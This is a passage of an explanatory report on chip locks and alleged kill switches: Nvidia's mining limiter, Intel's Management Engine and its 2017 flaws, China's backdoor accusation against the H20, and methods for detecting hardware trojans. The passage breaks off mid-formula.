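| Contact with the manufacturer | Regular, or a new file from time to time | To obtain the licence | None |
| Where the check runs | Software | Processor | Driver, start-up firmware and hardware |
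| What an owner gains by defeating it | Saves a fee | Saves a fee | Up to twice the mining income |
| Outcome | Still in use | Apparently discontinued | Outsiders removed it from most cards in under 15 months |

Nvidia and Intel told buyers about all three locks. None was designed to shut down a particular chip on command, unlike Intel's Anti-Theft service, which could lock a stolen laptop.

The locks differ in whether the burden falls on the owner or the vendor. Intel On Demand requires a valid file to activate features, so an owner can't unlock them by staying offline or refusing updates. Lite Hash Rate cards already had everything needed for full-speed mining, so an owner only had to keep the limit from taking effect. Virtual GPU licensing is close to fail-closed, so blocking the network hurts the owner.

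The most useful features for controlling a smuggled chip are a permission that expires, as in virtual GPU licensing, and a check inside the processor, as in Intel On Demand. None of the three products uses both to decide whether a whole chip may work. These products are evidence that manufacturers can build each feature, but they provide no test of the combination against an owner who would lose the use of an expensive chip.

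Of the three, only Lite Hash Rate gave many owners a strong reason to attack it. A miner with 1,000 cards, each earning $15 a day, would lose about $7,500 a day if a limit halved their output. The $15 figure is for the RTX 3090, which never had the limit, but the calculation shows why miners were willing to install almost any software that promised to remove it. Avoiding a licence fee is a weaker motive, and a business that does so also risks a lawsuit and the loss of technical support.

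### What a gaming-card limit implies for data-center chips

Nvidia designed Lite Hash Rate to slow cryptocurrency mining without slowing games and other programs, so it had to detect mining. A lock that stopped all computing would not need to tell programs apart, so the failure of Lite Hash Rate does not show that outsiders could defeat a lock on a Hopper or Blackwell chip.

NiceHash also did not publish its method, so it is not publicly known which part of the limit failed. The version of its software that restored 90% on the last two cards needed a recent Nvidia driver. This suggests that NiceHash bypassed the limit without replacing the official driver, and it is not evidence that anyone could forge Nvidia's signature. Starting a GPU whose signed firmware would not run would be a different and quite possibly harder problem.

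Nvidia's accidental release in March 2021 is more relevant to newer chips. A signature check can't stop software that was signed and released by mistake. Engineers developing a lock will probably need software without it for testing. If a signed copy leaked, any chip that still accepted it could run without the lock. Nvidia could make new chips reject the leaked version, as it did with the RTX 3060, but chips already in a smuggler's hands would be much harder to fix.

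Gaming cards also differ from data-center chips in who owns them. Many people had an RTX 30 card to experiment on, and once NiceHash had a working method, any miner could download it. Far fewer people have access to an H100 or a B200, which should slow down amateur efforts. But a company that depends on thousands of smuggled chips could pay specialists to work on the problem for months. NiceHash publicized each advance because it wanted miners to use its software, so Nvidia knew when its limit had failed. A company using smuggled chips would have no reason to announce that it had broken a lock, so a government relying on that lock might not find out.

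## What does Intel's Management Engine show about built-in remote control?

The Management Engine is a small separate computer that Intel has built into nearly all of its chipsets since 2008. A chipset is the group of support chips that connects a computer's main processor to its disks, network and other devices. Like the controllers inside an Nvidia GPU, the engine runs closed firmware that only the manufacturer can sign. Critics have called it a backdoor for years. Until 2015, Intel offered a service that could use the engine to lock a laptop remotely.

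### A computer beneath the operating system

The engine sets up the hardware, manages power and then launches the main processor, according to *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. Researchers at Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, took apart the version 11 firmware for that paper. Version 11 has its own processor, which Intel based on the 486, a PC chip from 1989, and its own operating system, a form of MINIX. The engine's first instructions, stored in read-only memory, check Intel's signature on the rest of the firmware.

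Intel's Management Engine is inside the chip that carries nearly all data between the main processor and outside devices, so it can reach almost all the data on the computer. The digital-rights group EFF wrote in May 2017 that the engine has direct access to the memory, screen, keyboard and network, and that the operating system cannot see what the engine does.

Servers also have a Management Engine, which runs a different version of the firmware called Server Platform Services (SPS). SPS does much the same job, according to mjg59's 2017 comment on the Linux news site LWN, *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode (Positive Technologies)*. A GPU server with an Intel host processor therefore probably contains Intel's closed controller as well as Nvidia's.

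People often confuse the engine with Active Management Technology (AMT), a program that runs on the engine in many business PCs. A company's IT department can use AMT to turn a PC on or off, see its screen and install a new operating system, even if the existing one has crashed. AMT receives commands through the PC's own network port, so it does for an office computer roughly what a BMC does for a server.

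AMT accepts remote commands only after someone provisions it by setting a password and connecting it to the network. EFF noted that PCs commonly came with AMT enabled but not provisioned. Intel still sells this kind of remote management. In November 2025, Intel announced that IT teams could use it through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, even on PCs that were down.

### Intel Anti-Theft

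Intel also openly sold a remote disable function, called Anti-Theft Technology. In a 2011 brief, Intel described how it worked on laptops with second-generation Core processors. If an employee reported a laptop stolen, the IT department could send it a message that Intel called a "poison pill". The laptop then locked and showed only the owner's contact details until somebody entered a reactivation code.

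The laptop could also lock without receiving a message. The lock could be triggered by a local timer, missed check-ins with the company's server, repeated wrong passwords, or the removal of a part such as the hard disk. A thief could avoid the poison pill by keeping the laptop offline, but the timer could still lock it. Reinstalling the operating system or fitting a new disk did not help the thief either, according to a manual for one of Intel's motherboards.

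Ordinary customers could buy the service. In 2012, Tom's Hardware listed Intel, McAfee, Symantec and Absolute Software as sellers. Customers could log in from any web browser to track and lock a missing device, according to McAfee's *Intel® Anti-Theft Service Help*.

Anti-Theft is a documented example of a remote disable function in mass-market hardware. It also had two features that would be useful against chip smugglers. It could lock the whole computer when regular contact stopped, and it ran partly in the chipset, so replacing the disk would not remove it. Intel warned that no system is completely secure, and the brief gives no figures on how often the lock worked against thieves.

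Intel's Anti-Theft differed from a GPU "kill switch" mainly in who controlled it. Anti-Theft did nothing until the customer subscribed and activated it, and the customer's IT department sent the lock command. A company buying GPUs to smuggle them would not activate such a service, so the manufacturer would have to turn it on before the sale and keep the buyer from turning it off. The buyer would also have more time and money to attack the lock than most laptop thieves.

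Intel ended the service on March 31, 2015, and stopped supporting it at the end of that year, according to Intel's *Error Message*, a support page for people whose computers had locked. Some computers stayed locked after the service ended, including a Sony laptop that a user named aalat1 needed to decrypt some important files. The user asked for the passphrase on Intel's forum and said McAfee no longer supported the product, but Intel's representative replied that the service had ended and suggested asking McAfee.

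A GPU lock that required regular permission would carry the same risk. Someone would have to keep issuing permissions and reactivation codes for as long as honest owners used the chips, even if the company or government program behind the lock had ended.

### The login flaw of May 2017

On May 1, 2017, Intel disclosed that an attacker could get past AMT's password check over a network. The flaw, CVE-2017-5689, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It affected business PCs with the first seven generations of Core processors if they had AMT or one of two related products, according to Intel (2017). Products with the flaw had therefore been on sale for roughly seven years.

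An attacker who used the AMT flaw gained the same powers as the company's IT department. According to EFF, the attacker could operate the computer as if sitting in front of it, start a different operating system and, with some work, steal disk-encryption passwords. The attacker could not read the computer's memory directly, because controlling AMT does not give control of the whole Management Engine. The computer's operating system made no difference, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Intel Active Management Technology (AMT) does not properly enforce access control* (2017). An attacker could also have shut the computer down, since that is one of AMT's normal functions.

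The attack worked over a network only if AMT was already provisioned, although someone with an ordinary account on the PC could sometimes provision it first. Consumer PCs with consumer firmware were safe, and so were servers running SPS. Cisco confirmed its UCS servers were safe too, but Lenovo said some of its ThinkServer models were vulnerable.

Intel wrote new firmware for every affected generation, but owners then had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to adapt and release it. Dell began releasing updates on May 17, while Toshiba expected to finish in July. Dell said in early May that it knew of no attacks using the flaw. But in January 2022, the US government added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

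### The firmware flaws of November 2017

The next set of flaws gave attackers a way into the engine itself. After Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported problems to Intel, the company reviewed the firmware and published eight flaws on November 20, 2017, in advisory SA-00086. According to Intel (2017), the flaws affected the first eight generations of Core processors and several other families. This time they also affected the server firmware and the Xeon Scalable processors that ran it.

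An attacker could crash the computer or run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see. The attacker could also impersonate the Management Engine, which would make security checks that rely on it largely meaningless. This is a serious problem for any system that uses attestation, because an attacker could control the component that verifies the computer's state.

These flaws were harder to exploit than the one from May. Seven of the eight required local or physical access to the computer. The eighth worked over a network, but only for someone who already had administrator access.

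Suppose an office had 1,000 recent Intel business PCs in 2017 and had provisioned AMT on 300 of them. An outsider who got onto the office network could have used the May flaw to take over those 300 PCs. The November flaws were probably present in all 1,000, but the attacker would usually have needed to get into each PC first.

Intel planned no fix for versions 6 and 7 of the engine's firmware because it no longer supported them. Even on newer computers, anyone who could write to the engine's storage could reinstall the old firmware, which version floors are designed to prevent.

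Intel is still finding and fixing flaws in the engine. Its February 2025 advisory, *2025.1 IPU* (2025), covers high-severity flaws in both the engine and AMT. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists another engine flaw, published in August 2025.

### A hidden setting that stops most of the engine

On August 28, 2017, between Intel's two disclosures, Positive Technologies published an undocumented way to turn off most of the engine. Its researchers had noticed a setting with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" in configuration files from tools that Intel gives to motherboard makers. HAP was a secure-computing program linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

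With the setting on, the engine prepares the hardware and lets the main processor start, but never launches most of its own programs. The researchers found no code that would let it leave this state before a restart. Intel told them computer makers had asked for the change because their customers were evaluating the HAP program. Intel also said it had tested the setting only to a limited extent and did not officially support it.

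The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) reported the discovery of a setting that stops the Management Engine and leaves the computer running. The setting is closer to the opposite of a remote kill switch, because it removes functions that an outsider might misuse. After the discovery, the laptop makers Purism and System76 announced that they would sell computers with the setting turned on.

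The setting does not turn the engine off completely. Positive Technologies warned that it does not protect against flaws in the start-up code or the kernel, the core of the engine's operating system. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to developers of the open-source firmware coreboot, Pearson (2017) objected to the word "disabled" for this reason. The objection was sound because several of the November flaws were in the kernel, and owners who had used the setting still needed Intel's update.

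Owners could not simply delete the engine's firmware, because a recent Intel computer will not start if essential parts of it are missing or damaged. If enough remains for the computer to start, it may still shut down after about 30 minutes. Positive Technologies explains that after certain failures the engine enters a recovery mode, which it can maintain only for a limited time.

An open-source tool called me_cleaner can remove much of the Management Engine's firmware, and some computers still run afterward. The tool could cut the firmware to 90 KB on earlier versions of the engine, but version 11 still needed about 650 KB. EFF warned that using the tool could leave a computer permanently unusable.

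The 30-minute shutdown is fail-closed, but it is not a remote disable function because nobody outside the computer triggers it. The shutdown does show that a manufacturer can make an entire computer depend on a small amount of signed code. Nvidia's GPUs depend on the GSP's firmware in much the same way.

### Is the engine a backdoor?

Whether the Management Engine is a backdoor depends partly on the definition. TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor?* says "of course it is", using Wikipedia's definition, which covers any method of bypassing a computer's normal authentication. That definition also covers most remote-management systems, including the BMC in every GPU server. But AMT is not a hidden backdoor, because Intel advertises it and owners can disable it.

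Intel denied the accusation in a statement by Steve Grobman, an Intel chief technology officer, quoted by TechRepublic. He wrote that the company does not put backdoors in its products and that they give Intel no access to a computer without the user's explicit permission.

EFF argued that any complex software contains mistakes, and that a mistake in a powerful controller is especially dangerous if the owner can't inspect or remove the controller. This criticism applies even if Intel is honest. EFF asked Intel for documentation, a way to audit the code and a supported way to turn the engine off. Until Intel provided these, EFF thought Intel processors might be unsuitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure. The November flaws, published six months later, were good evidence for this view.

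On October 16, 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China went further, accusing Intel of planting a backdoor and calling for a security review of the company's products. The association is an industry group with close ties to the Chinese state, according to CNN (2024).

Kankan News, a Shanghai news site, published the statement. The association cited the engine's access to memory and the network, the 2017 login flaw, and the hidden setting and its link to the NSA. It argued that if the NSA turned off the engine in its own computers while everyone else's kept running, the NSA would be protected and everyone else would be "running naked". It added that the code is closed, so users have only Intel's word that it is safe.

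Most of the facts in this argument are correct, but they do not prove that there is a backdoor. The NSA could spy through other people's engines only if it had a way into them, and the association did not identify one beyond flaws that Intel had already disclosed. An agency worried about ordinary security flaws would also want to turn off the engine. Positive Technologies, which found the setting, thought it was there to meet a typical government requirement to reduce the risk of leaks.

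The association did have a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment. Intel built a protective setting for customers evaluating a US government program but did not tell other customers about it. A Chinese bank or ministry with the same computers could have benefited from it too.

Its claim that Intel used remote management to monitor users had weaker support. The evidence was a serious flaw in BMC software and an Intel server board whose last firmware update, in December 2022, still contained web-server software from March 2014. These are evidence of poor maintenance, which could let attackers in, but not of Intel monitoring users.

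The statement was also partly political, criticizing Intel for accepting US chip subsidies and for telling suppliers to avoid labor and goods from Xinjiang. Intel had much to lose commercially, since by the association's figures it had about 91% of China's market for x86 servers, the most common kind, in 2022. China's internet regulator had begun a similar review of the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed its products that May (Geopolitechs, 2024, *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products*). Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying from Micron. Intel responded to the association by restating its commitment to safety and quality and promising to clarify the authorities' concerns.

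No public research has shown that the Management Engine contains a deliberate backdoor. Researchers would need to find, for example, engine code that accepts a secret command, and evidence that somebody put it there on purpose. The 2017 flaws were serious, but researchers cannot tell from a flaw alone whether the programmer made a mistake or meant to leave an opening. The login flaw would have been a poor choice of backdoor for a spy agency, because any rival who discovered it could have used it against American companies too.

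### Where the comparison with GPUs holds

The table compares Intel's engine with the controllers inside Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

| | Intel's Management Engine | Nvidia's GPU controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Reaches almost all data on the computer and controls its start-up | Control the GPU, its start-up and the work it does |
| Code | Closed and signed by Intel | Closed and signed by Nvidia |
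| Network access | Direct, on PCs with AMT provisioned | Only through the server |
| Can the owner turn it off? | AMT yes; most of the engine, through an unsupported setting | No documented way on Blackwell |
| Public scrutiny | Many years of research on ordinary PCs | Less research, on expensive hardware |

The Management Engine is most comparable to a GPU in its closed, signed code. Intel's firmware contained a setting that the company had added for a government program and left out of its public documentation. Outsiders published the setting about two years after version 11 went on sale. A GPU's firmware could plausibly also contain functions that most buyers don't know about. But Intel's setting limited what the engine could do, and it is not evidence that Nvidia has added a function to disable GPUs.

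Intel's engine has broader privileges than the GPU's controllers. It can interfere with everything a computer does, while they manage one component of a server. This difference may not matter much to an AI company, since the GPUs do most of the valuable work. An attacker who controlled the GPU's firmware could stop a training run or spoil its results without controlling the rest of the server.

GPUs differ from Intel's Management Engine in network access. An attacker could send commands over the network directly to AMT, which is why the May 2017 flaw was so dangerous, but a GPU has no equivalent way to receive them. In a GPU server, the BMC is much more like AMT than the GPU is, so it is the first place to look for a remote-control path like Intel's.

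GPU owners have less ability to turn off the closed controller than Intel's customers, who can disable AMT and, on many computers, stop most of the engine's other programs. Owners of Blackwell GPUs have no documented way to run them without the GSP's firmware.

Outsiders have also had a better chance to study Intel's engine than GPU firmware. The engine is in ordinary PCs that a researcher can afford to break, while an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Positive Technologies unpacked version 11 of the engine and traced how it starts. The GSP traffic that Gu and colleagues recorded would not reveal a function that nobody had triggered. Even on Intel's widely available hardware, the AMT login flaw went unreported for about seven years, so a similar mistake in GPU firmware could easily last as long.

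## Is there evidence of hidden kill switches in Nvidia chips?

As of early December 2026, nobody has published evidence of a hidden kill switch in an Nvidia chip. The main accusation came from the Chinese government in July 2025 and concerned the H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to sell in China under US export limits.

### The summons of July 2025

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The US government had banned H20 sales to China in April and lifted the ban in July, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

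The CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems, but did not describe any. It pointed out that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". In the English version that Schneier quoted, the experts revealed that the chips "have location tracking", which is a stronger claim because a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a product.

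The experts' claim may go back to a Reuters interview with Representative Bill Foster earlier that year. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster said that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts told Reuters they agreed. But his claim covered only tracking. He wanted a new law to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which he would have had little need for if Nvidia's chips already had a lock that did this.

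A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs notes that it could lead to a formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron failed in 2023, but the CAC had not announced one. Nvidia still had to prove that it does not use backdoors, according to heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*. That is hard for any company to prove about a product with billions of parts.

In the 16 months since the summons, the CAC has published no firmware, circuit image or traffic recording to support its accusation. Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using H20s, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing might have wanted fewer H20s in sensitive places whether or not they had a backdoor.

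### How Yuyuan Tantian thinks it could work

The most detailed public case came on August 10, 2025, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. Its article, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), describes several ways to build a shutdown or tracking function into an H20 but does not report that anyone has found one.

One method is to hide a circuit in the chip's power management. Once the chip had run for a certain time, or reached a certain temperature or voltage, the circuit would cut the power or set a voltage at which the chip malfunctions. Yuyuan Tantian gives the example of a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use.

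A usage limit like this could work without a network connection. Nvidia might not have to add a circuit, since the GPU's power controller already runs Nvidia's firmware. But 500 hours is about three weeks of continuous use. Chinese companies had been running H20s since 2024, so a limit that short would have stopped many of the chips well before the article appeared. A limit of 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years, would not have taken effect yet.

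Another method is to change the start-up firmware so that the chip starts only if it passes a location or authorization check. An authorization check is plausible because the firmware could look for a signed permission stored on the board. A location check is much less plausible because a GPU can get its location only through the server, which the owner controls.

Yuyuan Tantian adds that a backdoor in the H20 would do no collateral damage, since nearly all H20s go to China. This is a fair reason for a Chinese buyer to worry more about the H20 than about other models. But H20s use the same drivers as other Hopper chips, including the GSP firmware, so researchers in any country could search those files for suspicious code. A backdoor would be easier to hide in firmware stored on the H20's own board.

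Yuyuan Tantian also suggests that an update to CUDA or the driver could activate a backdoor. This is technically its most convincing claim, although the owner would have to install the update. Yuyuan Tantian adds that, with an internet connection, the software could copy files, record keystrokes and capture the screen. A driver does run with enough privileges to read files on the host. But an H20 has no screen output and few people type at a GPU server, so keystroke recording and screen capture are odd concerns here.

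The article compares the H20 to Intel's Management Engine when discussing tracking. The server's management controller would have been a closer match to the Management Engine because, unlike a GPU, it has its own network connection.

The article's best source is a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS proposed controls that would let a chip require a renewable licence, report its location, record how it is used or block its own use in a large cluster. It noted that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary functions. These are mostly ordinary security features, such as the signature check on firmware. CNAS was describing what the chips could be made to do, and it would have had no reason to propose the controls if Nvidia had already switched them on.

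CNAS also suggested that the US could relax export limits for companies that build in such controls. Yuyuan Tantian concludes that the permission to sell H20s is itself suspicious, but gives no evidence that Nvidia agreed to add controls in exchange for it.

The Chinese technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted by Asia Times, argues that the encrypted areas in Nvidia's chips make it technically possible to add a backdoor. These areas do make the chips harder to inspect, but any chip that keeps its cryptographic keys secret, including one from a Chinese company, needs some protected storage.

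### What Nvidia denied

On the evening of the summons, an Nvidia spokesperson told the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the company's chips contain no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs. On August 5, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, writing that the chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that adding them would be dangerous. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* describes his denial as categorical.

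If true, Nvidia's denial means the H20 has no existing function that lets someone track it or turn it off without the owner's knowledge, which is what the CAC seemed to be alleging. The denial deserves some weight because Nvidia is a listed company, and a false statement about its main product could bring lawsuits from investors as well as customers.

Nvidia's denial does not cover everything a Chinese buyer might fear. Reber described the chips as they were in August 2025, and Nvidia could add a shutdown function in a later update. An accidental security flaw could let an outsider take control, and Nvidia cannot vouch for what someone else does to a server after it leaves the factory.

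The location software that became public four months later did not contradict Reber's denial, because customers choose whether to install it and NVIDIA had objected only to hardware controls.

Reber also recommended "independent validation" as part of good security but gave no results from an outside audit of the H20. Buyers therefore have little they can use to check Nvidia's clear promise.

### What has turned up since?

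No public teardown of an H20 or any other Nvidia data-center chip has found a hidden shutdown or tracking function. The H100 study by Gu and colleagues is one of the closest public examinations of how such a chip behaves, but they were studying confidential computing, not looking for a backdoor.

According to Foster, Nvidia's representatives admitted in private talks with him that the company could install a tracking system in its advanced chips. If anything, this suggests that the system was not already there. But some news reports in November 2026 made the talks look like new evidence of hidden kill switches. For example, ynet's *What Isn't Nvidia Telling?* (Kahan, 2026) presented Foster's account as a secret admission.

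Other accusations about hidden hardware have been more specific than the CAC's. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips in servers made by Super Micro. The companies involved strongly denied it, and no definitive evidence has emerged, according to Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors*. In 2025, Reuters reported that undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, had been found in some Chinese-made power equipment. It cited unnamed sources and could not establish how many devices had been examined, according to Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*. Neither report has been proven, but both describe a physical object that another laboratory could look for, which the CAC's accusation does not.

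### How to look for a hidden function

The cheapest test is to record everything a GPU server sends over the network, including traffic from its management controller. Encryption hides a message's contents, but not its destination, length or timing. Testers can also change the conditions by setting the clock forward, cutting the connection or moving the server to another country. They would soon notice if the server regularly contacted an address that no installed program accounts for.

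This works well for tracking, because a tracker has to transmit. Even a hidden radio would need an antenna, and one of Schneier's readers asked how a designer could make an efficient antenna that doesn't look like one. A kill switch is harder to detect because it can stay inactive for years until a set date or a command triggers it.

Firmware analysis can find a function that has never run. Specialists translate the machine code into a more readable form, then look for places where it compares a value with a date, a usage counter, a serial number or a location. They trace what the code does after each comparison, and a branch that stops the chip is a strong lead. This would be slow with Nvidia's GPUs, because the firmware is large and specialists may first have to get past encryption on some of it. The signature check would also prevent them from testing a theory by running edited firmware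 on the chip.

A third approach is to compare chips. Testers could check whether an H20 draws more power than it should, or reacts more slowly to certain inputs. Ideally, they would compare it with a "golden chip", one they know to be free of tampering. Even then, such measurements can typically detect an added circuit only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the original design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). A Hopper GPU has about 80 billion transistors, so an added circuit with fewer than 8 million would probably escape detection, and a timer that cuts the power needs far fewer.

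Comparing one H20 with another would not reveal a kill switch that Nvidia had built into all of them. Comparing an H20 with an H100 might, unless the two are the same silicon with different parts switched off, as is common for cut-down versions. In that case, a hidden circuit would be in both.

Researchers are also trying to test chips without a "golden" chip, one known to be clean, for comparison. *COVERT* (2026) describes a method for trying to activate rare events inside an off-the-shelf processor, which might set off a hidden circuit. But a designer can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to hit by chance, such as a secret 128-bit number.

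### The Red Team vs. Blue Team study

The most direct way to check a chip is to photograph its circuits. Technicians grind or etch the chip away and take images with a scanning electron microscope, which can show details too small to see with visible light. Software then compares the images with the design files the manufacturer worked from.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well malicious circuits can be found by comparing a chip with its design files. They used four chips from successively denser manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers). One team made small changes to the design files as stand-ins for malicious circuits, and the other had to find every difference between the files and the real chip. Germany's federal criminal police took part, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study Based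 On 4 Different ICs*. The *Red Team vs. Blue Team* slides by Puschner, Moos and colleagues give a kill switch as an example of what an attacker might add to a chip.

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometer chip, the newest of the four. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers build a chip's logic. The researchers considered that rate, about one in 3,000, very good.

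This false-alarm rate would be a bigger problem on an AI chip. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs use a much denser process than 28 nanometers. If a GPU had a billion cells, the same rate would produce more than 300,000 false alarms to check. Better microscopes might reduce that number, and the Bochum team expected cleaner images to help detect the changes it had missed.

Better images may not be enough, though. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with an improved method. It caught every planted change in all four chips and gave fewer false alarms in three of them. But they found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same, or almost the same, in the images. For example, one cell might always output 0 and the other always 1. All four chips had such pairs, and the densest chip was clearly the most vulnerable.

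Dorschel and colleagues used swaps between lookalike cells to design a backdoor in a small open-source processor. The backdoor gives a program privileges it should not have, and an inspector could not see it in images like those from 2023. The 2023 team's perfect score on planted changes is therefore slightly misleading, because the team had not chosen its swaps to exploit the lookalikes. Dorschel and colleagues add that more sensitive imaging could tell some of the pairs apart but would be expensive to use on a whole chip. A designer who knows about the problem can avoid it more cheaply by not using those cells.

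### Very small malicious circuits

In 2016, *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* showed how small a harmful circuit can be. University of Michigan researchers added one to an open-source processor and had the chips manufactured. The circuit gathers a little electric charge whenever a particular wire switches, and normally the charge leaks away. An unusual sequence of instructions makes the wire switch so often that the charge builds up, and the circuit then gives the attacker's program full control of the processor.

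The circuit added in *A2* can be as small as a single logic gate, and ordinary test programs did not set it off. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on running tests or measuring power. Imaging is more likely to find the circuit, because it is physically on the chip but missing from an unaltered design file. The attack in *A2* gave a program more privileges on a simple processor. It did not shut down a GPU, although a designer could connect a similar trigger to a circuit that does.

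AI chips may be just as easy to alter. In designs for neural-network chips, researchers hid a trigger that needed only a few extra gates and enlarged the chip by about 0.1% at most, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. As a defence, *T-TER* (2019) proposes arranging a chip's wiring so that adding an *A2* circuit would leave visible signs. But only the designer can do this, so it doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the designer.

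### Why a buyer is worse placed

A Chinese laboratory could buy a hundred H20 chips, take them apart and photograph every layer. But without Nvidia's design files, it would have nothing to compare the images with. It would have to work out from the images what tens of billions of transistors do, then decide whether any of it looked suspicious.

Even the design files would not settle whether the chips contain a kill switch. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the original design is trustworthy and that someone tampered with it later, for example at the factory. But the CAC suspects Nvidia, which made the design. If Nvidia had included a kill switch, it would be in the files too, and the chip would match them.

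Imaging also destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine a sample but not the chips that will be installed in a data center. If someone had altered only one shipment in a thousand, a random sample would probably miss it.

Unlike an ordinary buyer, a government can fund a large laboratory to work on the problem for years. It can also demand documents, as the CAC did, and make access to its market depend on the answer. The most practical place to start would be the firmware, since that is where outsiders found the best-documented hidden lock so far.

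### The Polish trains

In 2022, several Impuls trains in Poland would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, serviced them. The manufacturer, Newag, had competed for the same maintenance work. SPS found nothing wrong with the trains and hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group, to examine the software in the trains' control computers.

The researchers reported that the software was written to disable a train under certain conditions. One was that the train had stood for at least ten days at certain coordinates, which matched the workshops of Newag's competitors. Other conditions involved a date or a replaced component. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that cleared the lock. They got the trains running again, found similar code in trains belonging to other operators, and presented the results in December 2023 at the Chaos Communication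 Congress, a hacker conference in Germany.

Newag said it had never put deliberate faults in its software, called the accusation slander and suggested that somebody else had tampered with the trains. It also sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. When the researchers gave an update at the same conference in December 2024, the litigation was still going on and no court had decided who wrote the code.

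The evidence that the locks existed is very strong. The trains failed in a way that matched the code, other trains had similar code, and clearing the lock made a train work again. The evidence about who installed the locks is more circumstantial. Newag gained from them, but the control computers apparently had no protection that would rule out someone else having changed them.

Finding a similar lock in a GPU would be harder in one respect. The researchers who examined the trains knew from the failures that there was something to find, and roughly where to look. No group of H20s is known to have stopped working for no apparent reason, so researchers would have to search tens of megabytes of code without knowing whether it contained a lock.

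The GPU case would be easier to prove in another respect, because a GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Anyone with a copy of a firmware file could check its signature. If somebody found a kill switch in a signed file, Nvidia could not plausibly blame a competitor or a repair shop. It could only say that the function was a mistake, that an employee had acted alone or that a thief had stolen its signing key.

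### Who would gain, and who would risk discovery?

Nvidia has little reason to add a hidden kill switch on its own initiative. It earns nothing when a customer's chips stop. If someone discovered the function, the company could lose its remaining sales in China, and customers elsewhere would ask what their own chips contained. Nvidia could not remove the evidence, because copies of the firmware are on servers all over the world.

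The US government has a stronger motive, because it could use a kill switch to stop Chinese AI clusters during a crisis. It has also tampered with hardware before. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 onward showed that the National Security Agency had intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers and installed hidden firmware in them.

However, that history is evidence against a switch in every H20. The government would need Nvidia's help to put one in the whole product line, and many engineers might have to know about it or be deceived. Intercepting a few shipments takes fewer people and would do less damage to American industry if a buyer found the altered part. The trackers that US officials reportedly hid in server shipments fit this pattern. A Chinese ministry might therefore reasonably worry more about the particular servers it receives than about the H20 in general.

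China's government had reasons to make the accusation whether or not it was true. It wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China state media says Nvidia H20 GPUs are unsafe and outdated* suggests that the criticism may have been part of a campaign to steer them away from foreign ones. Yuyuan Tantian's article supports this reading, because besides discussing backdoors, it says that the H20 is slow, that it misses a Chinese energy-efficiency standard, and that readers can choose not to buy it. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, quoted by Notebookcheck, argues that Beijing now sees Nvidia's chips as something to bargain with.

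Beijing risks very little by making an unsupported accusation. Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China, so it was unlikely to respond with more than a denial. Serious pressure on Nvidia would mostly hurt Chinese developers who depend on CUDA, so Charlie Chai of 86Research expected the pressure to be mainly symbolic.

Beijing made its accusation in public but did not follow up with proof, which is at least mild evidence that it had none. Proof would have embarrassed Washington and helped Chinese chipmakers more than articles alone could. Still, China might not have published proof even if it had some, because an intelligence agency could prefer to keep a discovery quiet, warn its own data centers and study how the function works.

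### What is the absence of evidence worth?

The absence of evidence counts for more when somebody would probably have found the thing. Suppose a buyer starts out thinking that there is a probability p of a hidden function in the H20. If the function exists, there is a probability d that someone would have found and published it by now. After hearing of no discovery, the buyer should lower the estimate to

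p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

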